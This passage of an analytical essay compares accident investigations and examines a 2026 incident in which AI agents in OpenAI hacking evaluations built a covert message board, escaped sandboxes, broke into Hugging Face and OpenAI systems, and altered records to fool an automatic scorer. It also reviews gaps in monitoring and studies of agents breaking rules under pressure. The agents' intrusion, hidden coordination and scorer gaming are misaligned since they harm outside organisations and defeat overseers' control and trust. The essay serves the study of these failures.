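The scheme still bears on AI because the worst errors were in how the government used the calculation. Officials treated an estimate as proof, removed most of the staff who might have questioned it, and applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. An AI model could replace the arithmetic without changing any of those decisions. A better model would have produced fewer false debts, but those debts would still have lacked a legal basis, because the law required people's actual earnings rather than an estimate. The scheme also gives reason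 to doubt that people will stop a harmful system once they can see how it works, since lawyers and tribunal members understood this one but had no power to end it.

### Who investigated, and with what powers

| | Uber | Cruise | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | NTSB, a federal agency | Quinn Emanuel, a law firm | Royal commission under a former chief justice of Queensland |
| Paid by | US taxpayers | Cruise | Australian taxpayers |
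| Power over witnesses | Could subpoena people and records | None, but Cruise gave full access to its staff and files | Could summon people, question them under oath and demand documents |
| Subject | Causes of the crash, including oversight | What Cruise told officials and the press, not whether its cars were safe | How the scheme began, why it continued and who was responsible |
| Possible result | Recommendations, without assigning blame | Advice to the client | Recommendations and referrals for prosecution |

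Welch (2024) notes in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Cruise paid for the review, and that GM hoped admitting its failings would help get the cars back on the road. The firm that conducted the review had Cruise and GM as clients, but its review is harsh and detailed, drawing on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff and contractors. Its main weakness was that the firm could not compel people outside the company to talk. Some dismissed workers who had been at the scene declined or did not reply, and the firm interviewed none of the regulators who accused Cruise of withholding facts.

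Public investigators have limitations too. The NTSB depended on Uber to play back and explain the data from its software, because nobody else could. The royal commission began in 2022, after a change of government, so ministers who had opposed the scheme decided what it would examine. This gave Morrison grounds to call it political, though much of the commission's case rests on documents officials wrote at the time.

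An earlier inquiry into Robodebt shows how much investigators depend on officials' candour. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and did not find it unlawful. The royal commission later concluded that the departments had misled his office about the legal advice. He was independent, publicly funded and had the legal power to demand documents, but he did not have public hearings at which officials had to explain under oath what had happened to the 2014 advice.

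## The unauthorised intrusions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone outside the test, and it learned of its part in the intrusion only a week after the attack ended. As with the Challenger accident, some people had seen warnings and the work went on. But the agents also found a new route after engineers had closed the old one, which a faulty part like Challenger's O-ring could not do.

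Most public knowledge of the case comes from documents published on 26 August. OpenAI issued a 37-page technical report and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did in the week of the attack. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and it worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

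### From the first note to the intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and meant to keep the agents apart from one another. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software packages.

Agents in earlier training runs had already misused that service. On 12 May, one of them needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents later reached Hugging Face by combining previously unknown software flaws with login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet.

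| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note on the shared service | OpenAI reports no reaction |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | After an alert, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
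| 4 and 5 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Responders discovered the takeover and shut the service down |
| 6 and 7 July | Lost their message board in the rebuild | Engineers rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI reports no reaction |
| 10 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody knew |
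| 16 and 17 July | Were working their way into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were affected |
| 19 to 21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led responders to the agents and then to Hugging Face. OpenAI went public on 21 July |

The repairs of 5 and 6 July fixed only part of the problem. The security team blocked the route by which the agents had gained administrator rights, removed the shared credentials and told the service's developer about the flaw. The repairs also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. Nobody had asked why agents in separate tests were writing to one another, so the repairs did not address it, and a new board was running the day after the evaluations resumed.

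According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company disclosed it publicly and informed law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have received the alert. Hugging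 Face might still have identified the source, because it had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

### Knowledge split between teams

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The two failures involved different people. The team that noticed the message board in late May had the most unusual information, that agents were communicating and getting onto the internet. The on-call staff of 27 June knew that agents in a hacking test were using the board and moving through the network. The responders of 5 July found a compromised service. By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of detection and response at that point did not know that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant. They therefore handled the outage as a software security flaw.

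This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, although the warnings at NASA did move up the hierarchy in weakened form. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the observation from May never reached the people who needed it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same facts more harshly. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he writes that on several occasions a team saw the agents communicating and decided not to halt the work or tell anyone senior. There is good evidence of a decision on 27 June to let the run continue. For late May, OpenAI writes only that a team "observed" the activity, which leaves open whether anyone considered what to do about it.

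OpenAI's summary mentions the team in May and the outage in July but leaves out the alert of 27 June, so its readers don't learn that responders had identified the message board a week before the outage.

The decision of 27 June may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about suspicious network activity could have looked like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and a responder without a suitable category has little reason to wake anyone up. But the responders had investigated beyond the alert and knew that agents in separate sandboxes were communicating, which should not happen in the test.

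OpenAI now requires on-call staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it fell on those who wanted to delay. The rule is probably the most useful of OpenAI's reforms, provided that people follow it when a pause is expensive.

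### Monitoring that did not cover the tests

Models of this kind reason in writing before they act, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked it for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. According to the technical report, monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research. The report does not state who left the evaluations out or whether anyone had proposed including them.

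The models also ran without the filters that block dangerous requests from the public. OpenAI had a sound reason for this, since filters would have hidden how capable the models were. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning does not change their scores.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring of these kinds of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had never seen. People who received earlier alerts had also let the work continue, on 27 June and again when the evaluations resumed after the takeover of 5 July. Another alert would have helped only if someone had responded differently.

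### Impossible tasks and no safe way to stop

The people who built ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might have no solution, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

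Part of that gap is unsurprising, since an agent that has solved its task doesn't need help. But OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work. It had given some agents far more working time than its customers can buy, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability. An agent with an impossible task and that much time had plenty of opportunity to look for a workaround.

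Training had also encouraged this behaviour. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of complex cheating became more common during one of the prototype's training runs. After the incident, OpenAI expanded the part of training that rewards a model for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping.

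The agents gained nothing from the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), a summary by one of the three outside investigators, explains that they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task within four hours. They concluded from the published description of the test that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check. According to METR, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. If METR is right, securing the answers better would not have removed the agents' main motive.

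### Who investigated

OpenAI promised a full account early on. In July it said it would carry out a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's safety committee (Fortune, 2026). Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to go further by releasing the details for others to study and providing $100 million worth of computing resources for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

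The outside investigation was serious but narrow. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions about the agents' behaviour. They received about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies. The table's May and June dates and the account of who knew what therefore rely on OpenAI's own statements.

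OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report. METR writes that, apart from the redactions it points out, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because there was too much text for three people to read, it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". METR admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its judgement in drafting and editing, but it stands by its findings. Investigators with a legal right to enter would not have had to worry about future invitations.

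Unlike Cruise's lawyers, who reviewed the company's conduct and not its cars, METR examined the AI agents in detail but did not review the conduct of the AI company.

### Other intrusions

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had a similar problem. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. This was a more ordinary failure than the one at OpenAI, because somebody had set up the boundary wrongly, whereas OpenAI's agents got through a boundary that was in place.

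According to The Decoder, METR had also documented dozens of further cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. It especially wants to know what drove the behaviour and how training and working conditions produced it. If several companies with different managers have had similar incidents, one company's failings cannot fully explain them. But the companies also share methods, tests and competitive pressure, so the pattern does not show that the models alone caused the incidents.

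### A misaligned model

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its makers did not intend. OpenAI gives misalignment more space than any other explanation. It calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of events. It also identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from other agents.

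The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence that unclear instructions cannot fully explain the intrusions. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused, but it resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". At least some of the agents, then, could tell where the limits of the task lay.

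How common the tendency was depends on which agents are counted. The attackers were about 58 per cent of the agents on the message board, but at most 3.5 per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Many of the others had solvable tasks or never came across the board, so the low figure is not evidence that they were well behaved. The 58 per cent figure covers agents that were mostly stuck and had already found one another.

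The agents tampered with records of their own work, chiefly to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This fits a model that will do almost anything for a passing score better than one plotting against its makers, though the intrusion at Hugging Face would have been the same in either case.

Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI's view that its problem is mostly "prosaic". There is a good argument for his position, since stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring restrain a model without changing what it tends to do, and a more capable model may get past them. But his objection is not entirely fair, because OpenAI also plans changes to training. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during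 the test. This shows that the models' behaviour depends heavily on the conditions people set, but it also implies that the tendency to attack remains when somebody leaves those instructions out.

### The objection to "rogue" agents

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues give a very different account in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (November 2026). They argue that words such as "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" present a product's outputs as the choices of an independent being. People at OpenAI set the goals, chose the safeguards and decided when to resume. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the term "AI model hazards" for conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They warn that an inquiry that starts from the model's behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself.

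That would reverse Elish's moral crumple zone, because the machine would be blamed for people's failures and, unlike the operator in Tempe, it cannot dispute the blame.

Their chronology is broadly persuasive but careless about two details. They attach the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June, but METR counted these between 8 and 13 July, so the June responders did not overlook activity on that scale. They also count 64 days from the first observation until OpenAI ended its experiments, but that runs to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down a last copy of the model. It had already blocked the ExploitGym evaluation on 20 July, after 55 days. Eight weeks is still a long time, and the decisions they criticise did happen.

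Nguyen and colleagues also contend that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. The events of 8 July count against a strong version of this claim, because the security team had just closed the routes it knew about. A weaker version still holds, because until 19 July nobody tried the simplest control, which was to stop the test and keep it stopped until someone understood what the agents were doing.

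Much of the dispute over language would disappear if both sides separated responsibility from explanation. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite whatever the dog's temperament, but the temperament still matters when deciding how high the fence should be. Likewise, OpenAI can be responsible for the attack even if its model was unusually prone to breaking rules. Calling the model misaligned becomes an excuse only if the inquiry ends there. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the attack.

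### A broken safety culture

David Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* blames a broken safety culture. A shared habit of treating strange behaviour as routine would explain why separate groups all let the work continue, in late May, on 27 June and on 7 July, although they knew different things and may never have spoken to each other. A single bad decision by an executive would not produce that pattern.

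OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem, common to all leading models and constantly being worked on, which is consistent with such a habit. People who see a model cheat every week may not be alarmed when it cheats in a new way. Vaughan described a similar response to the damaged O-rings. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Dismissing them for that reason would be strong evidence of a culture that punishes people for reporting bad news, but the timing alone does not establish why they were dismissed.

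OpenAI's response to the incident is weak evidence of a good safety culture. The company paused part of its training, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. These steps delayed its work in a competitive industry, but OpenAI took them after the attack had become public, when a company with a poor safety culture would also have had reason to act. Stronger evidence would be a pause that set the company back, made after a warning that no outsider knew about.

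The three decisions to continue, in May, June and July, are also weak evidence of a culture. OpenAI has not reported how often its staff stopped a run because of a similar alert. Robinson's diagnosis would be much more convincing if they almost never did than if they usually did and these three decisions were lapses.

### What would separate the explanations

The incident has some features of an ordinary technology accident and others peculiar to AI. Staff knew about the hazard, but the warning did not change the decision, as the organisational theories predict. The agents also returned by another route after a repair, which a mechanical part such as a valve cannot do. More detail about the sequence of events will probably not settle how much the organisation and the agents' behaviour each contributed. Four kinds of evidence would help more.

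- The on-call records of 27 June would show what the staff considered before they let the run continue. If someone wanted to stop it and a manager refused because of the schedule, that would support the charge of bad management. If it occurred to nobody that stopping was an option, the culture looks more important. If they had no authority to stop it, the fault lay in the rules.
- Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. A clear ban on leaving the test would make the model's behaviour more worrying. An instruction to succeed by any available means would shift blame towards the people who wrote it.
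- Researchers could run the same model on solvable tasks, or with explicit permission to give up, and run other models in the original conditions. OpenAI has locked the prototype away, so outsiders cannot do this without its help.
- The number of agents of each type would also be informative. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. If OpenAI launched equal numbers of both, the prototype was much more inclined to attack. If only one agent in twenty was GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models behaved about the same.

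OpenAI has withheld most of the organisational evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the technical report contains no reasoning by OpenAI's employees, and the company writes that a review of how it responds to such incidents is continuing separately. Its disclosures also need careful reading. In July OpenAI (2026) stated that no model planned for release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The technical report later revealed that a model from the same family as Astra, its next flagship, had taken part in the 19 July intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two statements are compatible, because they concern different targets and that model was not the version meant for release. But a reader of the first statement alone would have underestimated how closely the models involved in the intrusions were related to OpenAI's products.

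On 3 November Nguyen and colleagues listed inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of state attorneys general and, separately, the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California's attorney general has served a subpoena. Nguyen and colleagues also wrote that nearly everything known about the incident still came from OpenAI, METR and Redwood, Hugging Face's account and a conference talk by OpenAI staff, so the inquiries had added little to the public record by then. They cited an NBC News report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in a previously undisclosed case. Unlike METR, public authorities can compel a company to hand over documents, and they could usefully start with the records of 27 June.

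## Experiments on pressure, dissent, warnings and reliance on automation

Experimenters can repeat a small decision with one factor changed, which nobody can do with the night before Challenger's launch. They assign people to conditions at random, so the groups should differ only in that factor. The best experiments on social causes of accidents involve pilots, doctors and NASA staff doing something close to their real work.

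### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people notice when a manager takes a risk and is saved by luck. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who, under time pressure, had left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Only the ending differed between versions: the mission succeeded, the flaw caused trouble but chance saved the spacecraft, or the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager who lost the spacecraft.

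Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with medical decisions. FORRT's page *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* tracks attempts to repeat the work. It lists one, from 2023, which succeeded.

Dillon and Tinsley then had people operate a simulated rover whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think a failure had become less likely.

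It is rational to be somewhat reassured by a lucky escape, but usually not by much. Suppose an engineer thinks a part is equally likely to have a 5 or a 20 per cent chance of failing on each flight. She would put the chance of failure on the next flight at 12.5 per cent. After three flights without a failure, her estimate should fall only to about 10.6 per cent. If people already know the failure rate, a few lucky flights should not change their estimate at all.

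These experiments isolate one step of Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, in which people come to feel safe about a departure because it caused no harm. They leave out the rest of the process, in which people approve a series of slightly larger departures, each after colleagues have signed off on the one before. The NASA staff's ratings suggest that professional experience offers little protection against feeling safe for this reason.

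How people respond to a near miss can depend on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this with scenarios such as a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. People who interpreted the near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risk afterwards, while those who interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The wording of an incident report could therefore affect what its readers do next. In other experiments, messages stressing accountability or the importance of a project led business students and NASA managers to examine near misses more critically.

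Records from real missions are consistent with this. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen on anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA flights. Near misses were less likely to be reported when NASA put less emphasis on safety, but other things also changed at NASA over those decades.

### Crews that know each other

To measure how fatigue affects pilots, Clayton Foushee and colleagues at NASA put 20 volunteer airline crews in a full flight simulator (*Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, 1986). Half the crews had finished three days of frequent short flights no more than three hours earlier, and the other half had been off duty for at least three days. Each crew flew an ordinary route until an unexpected mechanical fault sharply increased the workload.

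The crews just off duty were significantly more tired than the rested crews, but an expert observer rated their performance as better. They also talked to each other more. This was probably because most of them had just flown together for three days, while most of the rested crews had not. According to the blog Isegoria, the researchers reanalysed the data by whether a crew had recently flown together and found that this mattered far more than fatigue.

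The explanation is plausible, but the study was not designed to test it. Most crews were either tired and familiar with each other or rested and unfamiliar, so with only ten crews in each group, the effects of fatigue and familiarity are hard to separate. A better design would include equal numbers of tired strangers and rested colleagues.

Accident records show a similar pattern. In the 1994 study of 37 accidents, the NTSB found that 44 per cent of the crews for which it had data were on their first flight together. It estimated that newly formed crews made only 2.8 to 10.5 per cent of flights at four comparison airlines. Its finding about unchallenged errors had no such comparison with ordinary flights. But the four airlines were not a random sample, and the board had selected accidents in which the crew had made mistakes.

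In an Air Force experiment, by contrast, permanent crews made more minor errors than newly formed ones. Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, compared nine permanent tanker crews with eight new ones on the same simulated mission, which included an emergency. The permanent crews made 4.4 minor errors per mission against 2.6, and the two groups did not differ in major errors. Barker and colleagues suggested that performance declines when people become too familiar with each other. This result and the earlier one could both be right if a few days together help and years together make people careless, but 17 crews are too few to establish that.

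A crew with plenty of information may still not act on it. A talk by Foushee, published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1990), describes a 1971 simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach. About 25 per cent of the aircraft hit the ground because nobody took over. Foushee blamed the way crew members dealt with each other. But some co-pilots may not have noticed in time. A comparison with captains who collapsed visibly would have helped to distinguish deference from inattention.

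### Sincere and assigned dissent

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as having someone who really disagrees. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation claim with others whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. A third either agreed too or argued for a high payment. In some groups this dissenter seemed sincere, and in others the experimenter had asked for the dissent. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases, so only the apparent sincerity differed.

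Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more reasons for the view they already held, while sincere dissent led them to consider other possibilities.

One objection is that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, so Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some did not know the advocate's opinion. The researchers also counted and graded the solutions people proposed, instead of only their thoughts. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate. The most surprising case is the advocate who agreed with the assigned position, because that person was sincere and still had less effect. The explanation given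 in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can properly argue with a person who is only playing a part.

The groups were brief and artificial, and better thinking does not guarantee a better decision. Roger Boisjoly sincerely opposed the Challenger launch, but his managers overruled him. Still, the experiments are relevant to Kroll and colleagues' proposal that AI organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", or extremely critical thinkers. A company will probably gain more by protecting people who already have doubts than by assigning the role of critic to whoever is available.

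### Rudeness in a medical team

Arieh Riskin, Amir Erez and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, studied 24 Israeli teams from neonatal intensive care units. Each team treated a mannequin representing a premature baby whose condition suddenly worsened because of a bowel disease. A supposed foreign expert watched and made mildly insulting remarks about the quality of medicine in Israel to half the teams, chosen at random, and neutral remarks to the others.

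Judges who did not know which teams had heard the insults scored the recordings on a five-point scale. The insulted teams averaged 2.6 for diagnosis, against 3.2 for the others, and 2.8 for carrying out procedures, against 3.3. They also shared less information and asked for help less often, which could explain much of the difference. But the experimenters varied only the rudeness, so they could not prove that poorer communication caused the lower scores.

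The rude person was an outsider with no power over the team. Rudeness from a senior doctor might do more damage because staff would have to keep working with that doctor, or less because they might be used to it. The trial still shows that a communicative or cultural factor can affect technical work within minutes.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when available evidence contradicts it. The early experiments were in simulated cockpits. In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani gave professional crews ambiguous signs of an engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the less damaged engine. Three-quarters of the crews with that checklist shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist.

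Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not report, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. These misses resemble the inattention of Uber's operator in Tempe. Students also showed automation bias in the strict sense, following the aid's wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time although they had learned that the gauges were always correct.

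In medicine, the best comparison of AI-assisted and unaided judgement came before the trials of language models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this loss.

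*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received correct recommendations throughout, and the other received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

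So training did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice, though the trial cannot show how much it helped because every participant was trained. The trial also had no group working without recommendations, so it shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they do worse with an unreliable tool than with none. The American experiment is better evidence for the second claim. Both experiments used written cases, and a doctor who can examine a real patient has more chances to notice that the advice does not fit.

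These results matter most where an organisation relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. In a hypothetical hospital, a tool advises on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them. A reviewer sees every recommendation and wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the 900 correct ones, which adds 18 errors. The table compares the outcomes if she follows 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and if she follows 30 per cent.

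| | No reviewer | Reviewer follows 80% of wrong advice | Reviewer follows 30% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that gets through | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Correct advice wrongly overruled | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Total errors | 100 | 98 | 48 |

In the middle column, the hospital pays someone to review 1,000 cases, and the review prevents two errors. If managers use the review to justify buying a cheaper tool or cutting staff elsewhere, patients may end up less safe than with no reviewer. Both reviewers would satisfy a legal duty to have a person approve each recommendation. The hospital could find out which kind of reviewer it has by occasionally inserting cases in which the recommendation is known to be wrong.

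One way to improve the check is to make people think before they accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had some participants either make their own decision first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. However, participants liked the most helpful designs least. A company that judges a product by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to remove the features that reduce errors.

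### How a system expresses doubt

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader suspects it is wrong. Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested whether expressing doubt helps, using 404 people who answered medical questions with an invented AI search engine. Some of its answers opened with a phrase of doubt. When the phrase was in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The difference may arise because first-person phrases sound more human. Participants followed some of the wrong answers even when these opened with a first-person phrase.

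Zhengtao Xu, Tianqi Song and Yi-Chieh Lee (2025), in *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, compared low, medium and high levels of expressed uncertainty. People trusted the system most and performed best at the medium level. This is a reason not to add a heavy disclaimer to every answer, but the best level presumably depends on how often the system is wrong.

Whether the doubt appears on the wrong answers matters more. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and puts "I'm not sure" on 25. A user checks only those 25. If they include 15 of the wrong answers, she catches three-quarters of the errors by checking a quarter of the answers. If the phrase appears at random, she will catch about five errors, and the other 15 or so will be among answers that look more reliable because they carry no warning.

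Language models assign probabilities to possible answers, and these probabilities could guide such phrases. Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people reading a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's probabilities, people judged its accuracy better. The method depends on those probabilities being informative, and it cannot help with wrong answers to which the model assigns a high probability.

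Sources and inconsistencies can also alert people to incorrect answers. Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Adding contradictions deliberately would make little sense, and better models will presumably produce fewer of them. Their errors could then become both rarer and harder to notice.

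### AI agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Udari Madhushani Sehwag, Shayan Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often AI agents break a rule under pressure. The simulated agents had a permitted tool and a dangerous one that they were not supposed to use. The permitted tool kept failing, while messages raised the pressure step by step, for instance by shortening a deadline or threatening a financial loss. The models used the dangerous tool in about 47 per cent of scenarios under pressure and about 19 per cent without pressure. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

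The study's strength is that it compares the models' behaviour with and without pressure. However, the scenarios were artificial, and the models may have recognised them as tests. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current products. The large gap between models is likely to be the more lasting result, because it shows that such systems do not inevitably break rules under pressure.

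*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 workplace tasks in which they could reach a performance target more easily by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each task had one version whose instructions demanded the result and another that only tied success to a performance measure. Across 12 models, agents broke constraints in 1.3 to 71.4 per cent of runs, and nine of the models fell between 30 and 50 per cent. When asked separately to judge such actions, models often classified them as unethical, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain every violation. Because both versions contained a target, the benchmark cannot show how often the same agents would have broken the rules without one.

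Groups can also change a model's judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Anita Keshmirian, Razan Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, either alone or in discussions of two or three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, every model rated the harm as more acceptable after a discussion. Human groups shift in the same direction. The models gave opinions rather than taking actions, but the result makes it more plausible that discussion contributed to an incident in July 2026, in which one of OpenAI's agents stopped attacking and then resumed after another posted "GO".

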